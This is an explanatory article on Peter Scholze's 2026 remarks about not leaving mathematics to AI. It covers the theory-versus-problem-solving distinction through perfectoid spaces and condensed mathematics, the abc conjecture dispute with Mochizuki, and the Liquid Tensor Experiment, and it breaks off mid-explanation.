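# Peter Scholze on why he will not leave mathematical problems to AI

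## What Scholze said on 23 October 2026

On 23 October 2026 the mathematician Peter Scholze told the German national public radio station Deutschlandfunk that he enjoys thinking too much to want to leave mathematical problems to artificial intelligence (AI). He said that AI had given answers to problems but had developed no new theory, and that mathematicians checking its work had already found errors. He also saw a danger for education, because training in mathematics teaches people to think about a hard question for a long time, and in his view AI threatens that.

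When Scholze made these remarks, some mathematicians had begun to wonder what would be left for them to do. In May an AI model from the American company OpenAI had refuted a conjecture that had stood for more than 80 years, and in early October the company published 377 mathematical results at once, according to *KI löst Matheprobleme* (2026), an article in the Berlin daily newspaper taz.

### Peter Scholze

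Scholze (born 1987 in Dresden) works in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometric methods to study equations in whole numbers. He received his master's degree from the University of Bonn in 2010 and his doctorate in 2012, and has held the university's Hausdorff Chair since October 2012, according to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics' *Peter Scholze Elected Foreign Member of the Royal Society*. In July 2018 he became a director at that institute, also in Bonn. The post was part-time at first, alongside the chair, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Peter Scholze*.

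In 2018 he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to mathematicians aged about forty or younger. His main achievement by then was the theory of "perfectoid spaces". The Max Planck Institute for Mathematics explained at the time that these are very large, complex spaces whose geometric properties helped to solve several old problems in number theory. *Professor Peter Scholze FRS*, a profile of him as a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, ranks him as the leading mathematician of his generation in arithmetic geometry. So when he complains that AI has produced no new theory, he is comparing it with the kind of work that made him famous.

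Scholze does not seek publicity. Spektrum's February 2024 portrait, *Verdichtete Mathematik*, mentions that he had turned down television appearances despite many requests. That is one reason to read even a few paraphrased sentences on the radio station's website with some care.

### Proofs, and programs that check them

A *conjecture* is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians believe to be true but have not proved. A famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic-Forscher will Riemannsche Hypothese mit KI gelöst haben* (2026), and it was still a conjecture when Scholze gave his interview. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million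 lines long, and the proof-checking program Lean has validated it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from basic assumptions or already proved results to the statement in question. If one step fails and nobody can repair it, the statement remains unproved, even if it is true. A single counterexample, a case in which the statement is false, is enough to disprove a conjecture.

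Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, but this works badly when the proof is very long or intricate. Around 2019, Scholze and his colleague Dustin Clausen built an ambitious project on a proof so complicated that neither could be sure it was right. A computer confirmed the proof in 2021, according to Spektrum's *Algorithmen*.

The tool for such a check is a *proof assistant*, a program that tests every logical step of a proof. It cannot check an ordinary paper, in which authors skip steps that they expect an expert to fill in. Somebody first has to translate the definitions, the statement and the whole argument into a formal language that the program can process, which is called *formalization*. *Lean* is the proof assistant that comes up most often in the events of 2026. If the Lean code runs without errors, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions and assumptions.

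Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, described what this changes in practice in a June 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*. He had formalized a recent result with more than 20 other people. They split the proof into many small steps, and each person proved some of them. Tao did not have to trust the contributors or read their work line by line, because Lean checked each piece. The interviewer brought up Scholze, who had collaborated on a Lean project even though, as he had told the interviewer, he doesn't know much about computers.

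The one job left to people when they use Lean is to make sure that the formal version means the same thing as the version in ordinary mathematical language. Valid code can contain a different argument from the one in the paper. On 6 October, shortly before Scholze spoke, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for one of OpenAI's most important proofs does not match the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

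That proof concerned a *Millennium Prize Problem*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven major unsolved problems. For more than two decades Grigori Perelman was the only person to have solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, as The New Indian Express notes. OpenAI's solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, appeared on 8 September 2026, six weeks before the interview.

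An *AI agent* is a language model that works through many steps on its own. It can try an approach, run a calculation, look at the result and decide what to try next. Companies often run many copies of an agent on the same problem.

### The wording of the report

The only source for the October remarks is a short news item by Deutschlandfunk (2026) summarising an interview on the station. It does not quote Scholze directly. Searches have found no recording or transcript of the interview. The text of the item does not link to audio, though some of the station's other news items do, such as *KI bedroht die Mathematik und stürzt Forscher in Sinnkrisen* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026), from 18 November.

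German news writers put indirect speech in a special form of the verb, such as *habe*, *wolle* or *sei*. This lets readers recognise reported words without looking for "he said", as they would have to in English. In this item, the verb forms show fairly exactly which statements the newsroom attributes to Scholze.

Deutschlandfunk first reports that Scholze has too much fun thinking (*zu viel Spaß am Nachdenken*) and therefore (*deshalb*) does not want to outsource it to AI. The word "therefore" makes enjoyment the reason for his refusal. The remark that AI has developed no new theory comes after *darüber hinaus* ("beyond that"), as a further observation. As Deutschlandfunk reports it, Scholze's choice does not depend on AI being bad at mathematics, and he could keep to it even if AI developed an excellent new theory.

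Scholze said that AI has developed no new theory and has "merely" (*lediglich*) given answers to problems. Mathematicians have already found errors while checking proofs, according to a sentence that doesn't name Scholze but whose verb is in the reporting form, which attributes the claim to him. It is unclear from the item which proofs he had in mind, or whether the errors were fatal or slips that an expert could quickly repair.

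The point about training appears only in the item's summary line. According to that line, Scholze finds it *schwierig* that AI solves mathematical problems. The word normally means "difficult", but it is also a polite way to call something problematic. The second meaning fits better here, because the line goes on to describe a harm. Students of mathematics learn to think about hard questions for a long time, and he fears that AI puts this way of working at risk (*Diese Methodik sei durch die KI gefährdet*).

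The news item is decent evidence for the substance of what he said, because the newsroom was summarising its own station's interview on the day it aired. It is poor evidence for the nuances. In a live interview, Scholze might well have qualified his claim that AI has developed no new theory with "so far" or "as far as I can see", and an editor limited to four sentences might well have cut those words. The item also doesn't show how long he talked about each subject, or whether he brought up the errors himself or was answering a question about them.

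An earlier interview supports Scholze's remark about enjoyment. In 2018, around the time of his Fields Medal, the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre asked him how long he ponders at a stretch once he has arrived at the office. "As long as possible", he replied, and laughed. He said he could sit there all day while, to an outsider, nothing happened, and that he needed unlimited time to think. This was years before anyone could have given a research problem to a language model, so his preference predates the argument about AI.

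Although Scholze contrasts theories with answers, he still needs concrete problems as a way into something larger. Asked in the same conversation how he goes about his research, he described a constant back and forth between basic structures he wants to understand and a concrete question. He added that it makes no sense to analyse something only in the abstract.

### What the newsroom added

After Scholze's remarks the item has a paragraph of background, and a hasty reader could easily take it for his opinion. It deals with a controversy among scientists over whether OpenAI has, as the company claims, solved a Millennium problem. Official recognition is still pending, the newsroom wrote. Scientists are also debating whether a "brute-force search" by thousands of AI agents counts as an achievement of the AI at all, if humans supplied the basic strategy and the mathematical path. (A brute-force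 search tries out a vast number of possibilities until one of them works.)

The newsroom stated all of this in its own voice, without the verb form that marks reported speech, and named no scientist who holds either view. Nothing in the item shows that Scholze doubts the Navier–Stokes proof or thinks of it as brute force.

The background paragraph also conflates two largely unrelated disputes, neither of which is Scholze's. One is about whether the proof is correct. By 23 October the doubts about that were narrower than the newsroom's phrasing suggests, because OpenAI had released the proof with Lean code, and Hansen, who had found the mismatch with the paper, still believed the code contained a solution. The other dispute is about credit, meaning how much of the work the humans did. Scholze's complaint would apply however these disputes were settled, because even when a proof is correct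 and an AI found it without human help, mathematicians may have an answer but no new theory.

### What kind of claims these are

Scholze's remarks need different kinds of evidence, and some need none. For example, he likes thinking and does not want to give it up. This is a fact about him that no AI result could refute, and it gives other people a reason to do the same only if they also enjoy thinking.

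One clear example from before 23 October 2026 would disprove the claim that AI has developed no new theory. But mathematicians have no agreed test for when a set of new definitions and methods counts as a theory, so readers could disagree about whether an AI paper contains one.

The claim about errors is also factual, but much easier to establish, because one confirmed mistake makes it true. By itself it carries little weight, since mathematicians find mistakes in human proofs all the time. Using it as an argument against relying on AI requires knowing how often the errors occur, how serious they are and whether the usual checks catch them. The item includes none of this information.

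The worry about training rests on the assumptions that students develop the ability to think for a long time by struggling with problems, and that they will struggle less if a machine can supply the answer. Both are plausible, but either could be wrong. Evidence would have to come from students, probably over years, and on 23 October mathematicians had had AI systems of this strength for a few months at most.

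### What he did not say

In Deutschlandfunk's report, Scholze grants that AI has given answers, which implies that it can solve hard mathematical problems. He had taken the same position six weeks earlier, when he and 24 other Fields medalists signed a public statement criticising how AI companies use mathematical problems as a benchmark. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, points out that the signers did not dispute that AI models now solve major open problems, but denied that this was the point of mathematics.

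In the item, Scholze's claim about AI developing a theory is in the past tense, and he does not predict that AI will never develop one. He did not call AI proofs generally unreliable or tell other mathematicians to stop using AI. The sentence about outsourcing refers to Scholze, as it begins with *er selbst* ("he himself").

The date also limits his claims. Three days after the interview, OpenAI announced results on three more long-standing problems, including another Millennium problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results do not affect whether Scholze was right about the record as of 23 October, but they matter a good deal to anyone who repeats his words in December as a description of what AI has done.

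## What a new theory is, shown by Scholze's own work

Scholze says that AI has given answers but developed no new theory. Mathematicians distinguished *problem-solving* from *theory-building* long before AI could do either. Problem-solving means settling an existing question with a proof or a counterexample. Theory-building means creating new definitions and general results that let mathematicians ask and answer many further questions.

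### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from around 2000, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers sorts mathematicians by whether they would rather say that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. He thinks most would see some truth in both statements, but few would agree equally strongly with each. His example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer in 1984 that he had practically never started from a problem, but followed his curiosity and let questions emerge. Paul Erdős leaned toward solving problems. He left behind an enormous number of problems and solutions, but mathematicians associate him less with developing theory. Gowers calls the labels "theory-builder" and "problem-solver" useful oversimplifications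 that describe people's priorities, since nobody does only one kind of work.

Gowers wrote the essay to defend the problem-solvers at a time when theory was more fashionable and many theorists saw combinatorics (roughly, the study of finite structures such as networks) as a collection of isolated puzzles. He replied that an answer can matter because of its method. Erdős, for example, proved that every link in a large network can be coloured red or blue so that no sizeable group of points has links of only one colour among them. Without constructing such a colouring, he calculated that if the links were coloured at random, the expected number of one-coloured groups would be below one, so at least one colouring must have none. The result has few applications, but a generation of mathematicians learned from the argument to try random choices, and problems that had looked impossible became almost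 trivial. Anyone who shares Gowers's view would hesitate to call such a proof "merely" an answer.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, written in 1993, the American geometer William Thurston measures progress by whether people come to understand mathematics better. He supports this with two episodes from his career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the field, although many interesting questions remained. The theorems were correct, but newcomers found them hard to learn and saw little credit left to win. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining his concepts. He sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs, and that field thrived. Thurston concluded that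 other mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proofs.

This is one man's account of his own career, and he had a stake in it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of speculative mathematics.

Scholze strongly favours theory. "I'm not that much interested in theorems or proofs," he told the mathematician Maria Yakerson in 2021, according to a Quanta article quoted in Language Hat's *Language in Botany and Math*. He wanted to find definitions that make interesting theorems easy to state and prove. His model is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. Scholze told Forschung & Lehre that research in many neighbouring fields would be unthinkable today without Grothendieck's definitions, and he meant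 "unthinkable" literally.

### Two kinds of numbers

Perfectoid spaces, the theory that made Scholze famous, connect two number systems that look alike and behave differently.

One of them is the *p-adic numbers*, written Qₚ, where p is a prime number such as 2 or 3. They come from a different way of measuring size. In the 2-adic numbers, a whole number is small if a high power of 2 divides it, so 8 has size 1/8 and 1,024 has size 1/1,024. Now consider the sum

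1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −1

This is absurd with the usual notion of size but true in the 2-adic sense. The running totals 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on differ from −1 by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These differences shrink towards zero 2-adically, so the totals approach −1. (The school formula for a geometric series, 1/(1 − r), also gives −1 for r = 2.) In *Leidenschaft Mathematik*, a University of Bonn interview about his Fields Medal, Scholze compared p-adic numbers with the power series that analysts use to study functions.

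The other system, Fₚ((t)), consists of actual power series in a variable t. For p = 3, the coefficients are 0, 1 and 2, and they add and multiply as on a clock with three hours. A 3-adic number looks similar, with powers of 3 in place of powers of t, but its arithmetic involves carrying. In the 3-adic numbers, 2 + 2 = 4, which is 1 plus a carried 3, while in F₃((t)), 2 + 2 = 1 and nothing carries over.

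In F₃((t)), 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians say that this system has *characteristic* 3, whereas the 3-adic numbers have characteristic 0, because adding ones there never gives zero. Characteristic p is often easier to work in. The cube of x + y is x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³, and if 3 equals 0, the middle terms vanish and only x³ + y³ remains. In characteristic p, taking p-th powers likewise preserves addition as well as multiplication. Scholze's doctoral adviser, Michael Rapoport, explains in *The work of Peter Scholze* (2019) that this extra symmetry, called the Frobenius map, simplifies many algebraic problems.

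Jean-Marc Fontaine and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger found that the two systems become more alike when one adds roots to them. For example, one can add to Q₃ the cube root of 3, the ninth root, the 27th root and so on. If r is the 27th root of 3, then 3 = r²⁷, so a carried 3 lands 27 places along instead of one. Each further root moves the carry farther away, so it matters less.

Their theorem makes one part of this resemblance exact. If one adds all p-power roots of p to Qₚ, and all p-power roots of t to Fₚ((t)), the two resulting fields have the same *absolute Galois group*. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and its absolute Galois group consists of the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations over it. The fields themselves still differ, because one has characteristic 0 and the other characteristic p.

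### Tilting

Simply replacing t with p to get from one system to the other can give inconsistent results, as Scholze (2013) shows with an example in *Perfectoid Spaces*, a survey of the theory. For p = 3, the equations X² − 7tX + t⁵ = 0 and X² − tX + t⁵ = 0 are the same, because 6t = 0 in characteristic 3. Replacing t with 3 gives two different equations, X² − 21X + 243 = 0 and X² − 3X + 243 = 0. Taking p-power roots of the coefficients many times before the replacement shrinks the discrepancy, until the choice between the two original equations no longer affects which field the solutions generate.

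*Tilting* turns this trick into a general construction. Fontaine had devised it for fields, and Scholze (2011), in *Perfectoid spaces*, his doctoral thesis, extended it to geometry. It begins with a *perfectoid field* K, which is roughly a field of p-adic type that contains enough p-power roots. For p = 3 the construction runs as follows:

1. The new numbers are infinite sequences of elements of K in which each entry is the cube of the next one. For example, the sequence that starts with 3, its cube root and its ninth root is a single new number, and it plays the part of t.
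2. To multiply two sequences, multiply them entry by entry.
3. Addition takes more work, because the cube of a sum is not normally the sum of the cubes. To find the opening entry of the sum, go n places along both sequences, add the entries there, cube the result n times, and let n grow. The other entries work the same way.

The results in the last step converge because cubing shrinks errors by making them divisible by higher powers of 3. For example, 1 and 4 differ by 3. Their cubes, 1 and 64, differ by 63, a multiple of 9, and their ninth powers, 1 and 262,144, differ by a multiple of 27.

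The new field also has characteristic 3. The number 1 corresponds to the sequence 1, 1, 1, …, and adding three copies of it gives 3, then 3³ = 27, then 3⁹ = 19,683, and so on. These numbers tend to zero in the 3-adic sense, so 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 in the new field. This field is called the *tilt* of K.

Scholze defined *perfectoid spaces*, geometric objects that have enough p-power roots in the same sense, and proved that tilting works for them too. Every perfectoid space over K has exactly one counterpart over the tilt of K, and the maps between spaces correspond as well. Rapoport describes the theorem of Fontaine and Wintenberger as the simplest, zero-dimensional case of this correspondence.

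### Moving a question to where the answer is known

Scholze built all this to attack Pierre Deligne's *weight-monodromy conjecture*. The conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations with p-adic coefficients. Mathematicians attach to each shape a series of vector spaces, its cohomology groups, which record features such as holes. The i-th group splits into pieces with weights between 0 and 2i, and an operator called monodromy lowers the weight by 2. Deligne conjectured that the pieces are symmetric about the middle weight i, in the sense that, for every j, applying the operator j times matches the piece of weight i + j exactly with the piece of weight i − j.

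Deligne had proved the corresponding statement in characteristic p. For p-adic coefficients, mathematicians knew the conjecture held in dimension at most 2 and for some special families. In 2011 Scholze called it "wide open".

In rough outline, his proof for a smooth shape X defined by a single equation starts by adding the p-power roots, so that the coefficients lie in a perfectoid field. Tilting then gives a map from the space over the tilt to the original space. The set of points that this map sends to X is a kind of fractal, which no polynomial equation describes. Even for the straight line x + y + z = 0, with p = 3, it is a limit of the curves x³ + y³ + z³ = 0, x⁹ + y⁹ + z⁹ = 0 and so on, whose degrees grow without bound. Deligne's theorem does not apply to such a set.

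So Scholze thickened X a little and proved that the preimage of the thickened shape contains an ordinary shape Y, defined by a polynomial in characteristic p. The cohomology of X fits inside the cohomology of Y. Because the two fields have the same Galois group, the weights and the monodromy operator carry over, and Deligne's theorem about Y gives the result for X.

Scholze's theory became famous, but it did not fully solve the problem he invented it for. The approximation step works on the defining equations one by one, which restricts the proof to *complete intersections*, shapes that need no more equations than their dimension suggests. The general conjecture would follow if one could approximate the fractal in every case, but nobody knew how. *Perfectoid covers of abelian varieties and the weight-monodromy conjecture* (2023) extends the method to further shapes. *Formality for rigid-analytic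 spaces satisfying the weight-monodromy conjecture* (July 2026) still assumed the conjecture for the spaces it covers.

### Condensed mathematics

Scholze's later project with Dustin Clausen started instead from a defect in the foundations. Mathematicians often want to do algebra with objects that also have a *topology*, a notion of which points lie close together, but algebra and topology do not combine well.

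In *Lectures on Condensed Mathematics*, the notes of his 2019 course in Bonn, Scholze (2026) illustrates the defect with two copies of the real numbers. One has the usual topology, in which 0.001 is close to 0. In the other, the "discrete" copy, no number is close to any other. A map sends each number in the discrete copy to the same number in the usual copy. Algebraists judge such a map by its *kernel*, which is what it sends to zero, and its *cokernel*, which measures what it fails to reach. Here both are trivial. In well-behaved algebra the two copies would then have to be the same, but their topologies differ.

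Condensed sets fix this by recording more than points. A *condensed set* assigns a collection of data to each of a large family of test spaces. For an ordinary topological space, the data are the continuous maps from the test space into it. One test space consists of the points 1, 2, 3, … together with a limit point, and a continuous map from it into the real numbers is a convergent sequence with its limit. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0 in the usual copy, but not in the discrete copy, where a sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing. The map therefore misses this sequence, so its cokernel is nontrivial even though its only point is zero, and the algebra works again.

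Scholze (2021) claims in *Condensed Mathematics*, a talk abstract, that this change resolves all the foundational problems he lists there. The key definition came out of his earlier work with Bhargav Bhatt. Scholze had noticed an odd feature in that work and thought it was a bug, until Clausen explained that it was exactly what they needed. Clark Barwick and Peter Haine set up closely related foundations in 2019. The proof that a computer confirmed in 2021 is part of Scholze and Clausen's project.

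### How to recognise a theory

These examples suggest three things to look for in a theory: new definitions, use by other people on questions the author did not have in mind, and questions that nobody could have stated before.

A good definition simplifies something that used to be awkward. Gerd Faltings had proved that certain pairs of infinite towers of spaces are in a sense the same, but the statement was very ad hoc. Scholze pointed out in 2013 that with perfectoid spaces one can simply say that two spaces are isomorphic. Novelty is harder to judge, because Ofer Gabber and Lorenzo Ramero had already studied nearly the same fields under the name "deeply ramified". Kiran Kedlaya and Ruochuan Liu also found part of the correspondence independently, though not the full tilting equivalence or its use for Deligne's conjecture. Scholze himself has described much of what he does as rephrasing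 other people's work. A strict reader could use such precedents to deny that almost any theory is new, so I put more weight on what a definition lets people do.

Perfectoid spaces did very well by that measure. Rapoport lists several results in commutative algebra, some distance from the original problem, that others had proved with them by 2019. One is Melvin Hochster's direct summand conjecture, which Yves André and Bhatt proved. nLab's *perfectoid space* describes work by Ana Caraiani and James Newton that uses the theory to study elliptic curves over new number systems.

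The theory also raised new questions. In his 2013 survey, Scholze asked two that make no sense without his definitions: whether a space must be perfectoid if it can be covered by perfectoid pieces, and whether one can always approximate his fractals by ordinary shapes.

It takes time to see whether others use a theory. A seminar in Bonn worked through an early version of Scholze's thesis in the summer of 2011, and the paper is dated November of that year. A five-day workshop was held in California in February 2014, and its announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Perfectoid Spaces and their Applications*, already mentioned a number of striking advances. A winter school in Arizona followed in March 2017, and Scholze received the Fields Medal in August 2018, almost seven years after the paper. Specialists saw the theory's value much sooner, but even they needed time to use it. A theory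 that an AI system first produced in the summer of 2026 could hardly have built such a record by 23 October.

The line between problem-solving and theory-building is also blurry. Rapoport had suggested the weight-monodromy conjecture to Scholze, along with the idea of reducing it to characteristic p after adding many roots. Early on, the project would have looked like a doctoral student's attempt to solve one well-known problem. Erdős's random colouring is also hard to classify, because it introduced no important definition but other people used the idea widely.

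Some problems attract mathematicians because solving them would probably require a new method. Gowers spent many months on the question of how large a two-coloured network must be to guarantee that it contains a one-coloured group of a given size. He knew that many colleagues would see it as a puzzle, but he valued it because he thought a clever trick was very unlikely to solve it, so a solution would almost certainly bring a major new technique.

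## Scholze and doubtful proofs, 2018 to 2022

Number theorists likewise expected a proof of the *abc conjecture* to be very hard, because so much would follow from it. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced one, based on a large theory of his own. Scholze later became its best-known critic, and the argument about it is still going on. In December 2020 Scholze asked other mathematicians to check one of his own proofs with a computer because he was not certain it was right, and the check succeeded.

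### The abc conjecture

The conjecture is about equations a + b = c between positive whole numbers that share no prime factor. Each equation has a product, found by multiplying the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, far more than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, they are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30, slightly less than 32. The product is rarely smaller than c. This happens in only seven of the 3,044 such equations with a and b between 1 and 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018).

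There are still infinitely many exceptions. In 1 + 8 = 9 the product is 6, in 1 + 80 = 81 it is 30, in 1 + 728 = 729 it is 546, and one can continue through all the powers of 9. The conjecture limits how far c can exceed the product. If rad(abc) stands for the product of the primes, then for every ε > 0 the inequality

c > rad(abc)^(1 + ε)

holds for only finitely many equations. With ε = 0.02, for example, 5 + 27 = 32 is no longer an exception, because 30 to the power 1.02 is about 32.11. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the conjecture in 1985.

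Number theorists care about the conjecture because results like Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a strong version of it in a few lines. Suppose that c were always smaller than the square of the product. In a solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ without common factors, the distinct primes dividing x, y and z multiply to at most xyz, which is less than z³. So zⁿ would be less than z⁶, and n could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for the remaining exponents, 3, 4 and 5, by the 1820s.

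### The step that Scholze could not follow

Mochizuki's four papers run to more than 500 pages and draw on about 500 pages of his earlier work. Scholze was 24 when he first read them. He found long theorems with very short proofs, which struck him as valid but insubstantial. The exception was Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, on which the whole proof of abc depends. Its proof takes nine pages, and partway through Scholze could no longer follow the argument at all. He believed the proof was flawed, but for about five years he said so only when people asked him, in case others found ideas he had missed.

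Other readers got stuck in the same place. After a workshop in Oxford in late 2015, Brian Conrad of Stanford University received unsolicited emails from three mathematicians, including Scholze, who had all understood the papers until they reached this proof. In late 2017 a rumour spread that a journal had accepted the papers, and Scholze decided to speak publicly. He told Quanta Magazine that the discussion had become "too sociological", with everybody saying that the argument didn't feel like a proof without identifying where they stopped understanding it. He identified that point in a comment on a colleague's blog.

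Shigefumi Mori, a Fields medalist in Kyoto, then offered to arrange a meeting. Scholze brought Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt, an expert in Mochizuki's field, anabelian geometry. The field studies how much of a shape one can reconstruct from a group of symmetries attached to it. Mochizuki (2019) writes in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15* that he and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi talked with them on five days between 15 and 20 March 2018, usually from ten in the morning until after five. Neither side persuaded the other. In July 2018 Scholze and Stix wrote in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

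### What the objection is

Mochizuki starts with a well-known way of turning each equation a + b = c into an elliptic curve, a cubic equation whose graph crosses the horizontal axis at 0, a and −b. The conjecture follows from an inequality between two numbers attached to the curve, s and d. The first grows with the size of a, b and c, and the second depends on the primes involved. Mochizuki aims to show that d limits s.

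In simplified form, the step that Scholze and Stix dispute works as follows. Choose a prime ℓ and let j run from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2. Corollary 3.12 is supposed to give, approximately,

−s ≤ (average of j) · d − (average of j²) · s

The real argument uses a large prime ℓ, but ℓ = 5 is enough to show the idea. Then j takes the values 1 and 2, the average of j is 1.5, the average of j² is 2.5, and the inequality becomes −s ≤ 1.5d − 2.5s. This simplifies to s ≤ d, a limit of the kind that Mochizuki needs. Without the factor j², the inequality becomes −s ≤ 1.5d − s. The two terms with s cancel, leaving 0 ≤ d, which is true but puts no limit on s.

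The proof therefore depends on whether j² belongs in the inequality. The two sides of the inequality start out in different copies of the real numbers, and comparing them requires a conversion, much as comparing prices in two countries requires an exchange rate. In Kyoto, Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the copies and conversions. They found that, with the j² in place, following the conversions all the way round to the starting copy makes a number j² times too large. If one makes the conversions consistent, j² disappears and the inequality becomes empty.

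Scholze and Stix presented this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the diagram is consistent up to a "blurring", a tolerance built into his theory. They thought the blurring would have to be at least of the order of ℓ² to absorb the discrepancy, which would make the resulting inequality too weak to use.

### Mochizuki's reply

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) replied that the loop of conversions never occurs in his proof, so nobody has to make it consistent. By his account, the two sides carry different ring structures (ways of adding and multiplying), which one must keep apart. He places objects from both sides in a common container, which introduces some blurring, and measures them there with a single notion of volume. He wrote that the contradiction arises only because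 his critics merged things that his theory distinguishes, and that one can ruin any argument that way.

Scholze and Stix acknowledged that they had simplified a great deal. They treated identical copies of an object as one object, and argued that Mochizuki could not explain to them why this was not allowed. Their report therefore doesn't refute every possible reading of the papers. Kiran Kedlaya, who had studied the proof in depth, told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Stix had found a way in which the argument cannot work, so a correct version would have to do something different and much more subtle.

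It was up to Mochizuki to show what that was, because an author who claims a theorem has to be able to justify its steps to other experts. He complained that his critics had given no rigorous proof of their negative claims, but a reader who asks for a missing step doesn't have to prove that nobody could supply it. James Douglas Boyd, who later interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share the critics' concerns. In a discussion under Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), he compared the separate labels to running the two sides of a faulty equation on two computers so that no error message appears, whereas Scholze and Stix ran both sides on one.

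### From publication to 2026

In April 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, but the editors told the press that he had recused himself, as Phys.org reported in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Scholze told the news agency Kyodo that the decision surprised him and that his position was unchanged, according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*. By then his criticism was more sweeping than in his first public comment, where he had said only that he couldn't follow. In a 2020 blog comment he wrote that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". The papers appeared in print in March 2021.

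Even after publication, most specialists still regard the conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* (August 2026). Joshi takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix wrongly concluded that the structures it needs cannot exist, and that his own work repairs the proof. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and the experts Woit asked were pessimistic about it.

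In the same blog discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow explained why a proof assistant such as Lean may not be able to resolve whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture. If Mochizuki has a correct proof, somebody who understands it and knows Lean can formalize it, which would settle the matter at once. If he doesn't, the attempt will fail, but he can always blame the people who tried. No program can show that a text written for humans lacks a proof. Lean could refute Mochizuki only by verifying a disproof of the abc conjecture itself, and Chow thinks nobody believes that one exists.

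Chow also saw no sign that Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the proof, but that changed within months. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), a progress report from April, discusses Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. It includes skeleton code for the step to Corollary 3.12. Such code sets out the structure of an argument and leaves the hard parts to be filled in.

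Project LANA, a separate Japanese effort working at full scale since September 2024, aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to test Mochizuki's theory. On 17 July 2026, in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, the project announced that it was suspending judgement on whether the theory proves abc. Many of its members find the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from the preceding theorem unclear, and the project doesn't yet know whether this is a gap in the proof or their own failure to understand it. So eight years after the visit to Kyoto, a group that takes neither side has stopped at the same step where Scholze stopped in his twenties. This is evidence that the papers don't explain the step adequately, though it doesn't show that the step is wrong.

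### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze had a doubtful proof of his own. It belongs to condensed mathematics, his project with Clausen, and it makes the real numbers fit into that framework. On 5 December 2020 he published a challenge on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who promotes Lean. Scholze (2020), in *liquid tensor experiment*, asked for a formal proof of this theorem:

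Let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1 be real numbers, S a profinite set and V a p-Banach space. Then

Extⁱ(Mₚ′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1,

where Ext is computed among condensed abelian groups.

A *profinite set* is a limit of finite sets. One example is the set of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, which one can approximate by keeping only the first ten digits of each sequence, then the first twenty, and so on. A *p-Banach space* is a complete vector space with a notion of size in which doubling a vector multiplies its size by 2ᵖ. The elements of Mₚ′(S) are *measures*, which spread positive or negative weight over S. If S has two points, a measure is a pair of numbers (x, y), and its size is |x|ᵖ′ + |y|ᵖ′.

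Ext¹ records the ways to build a larger object that contains V and leaves the space of measures when one divides out V. One way is to put the two side by side, and Ext¹ = 0 means that every other way is equivalent to this one. The higher Ext groups measure subtler obstructions of the same sort. The theorem rules out all of these obstructions, which Scholze and Clausen need in order to do analysis with real numbers in their new setting.

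For small exponents, the measures of size at most 1 do not form a convex set, and many standard tools of analysis rely on convexity. When p′ = 1/2, for example, the measures (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) has size √½ + √½, about 1.41.

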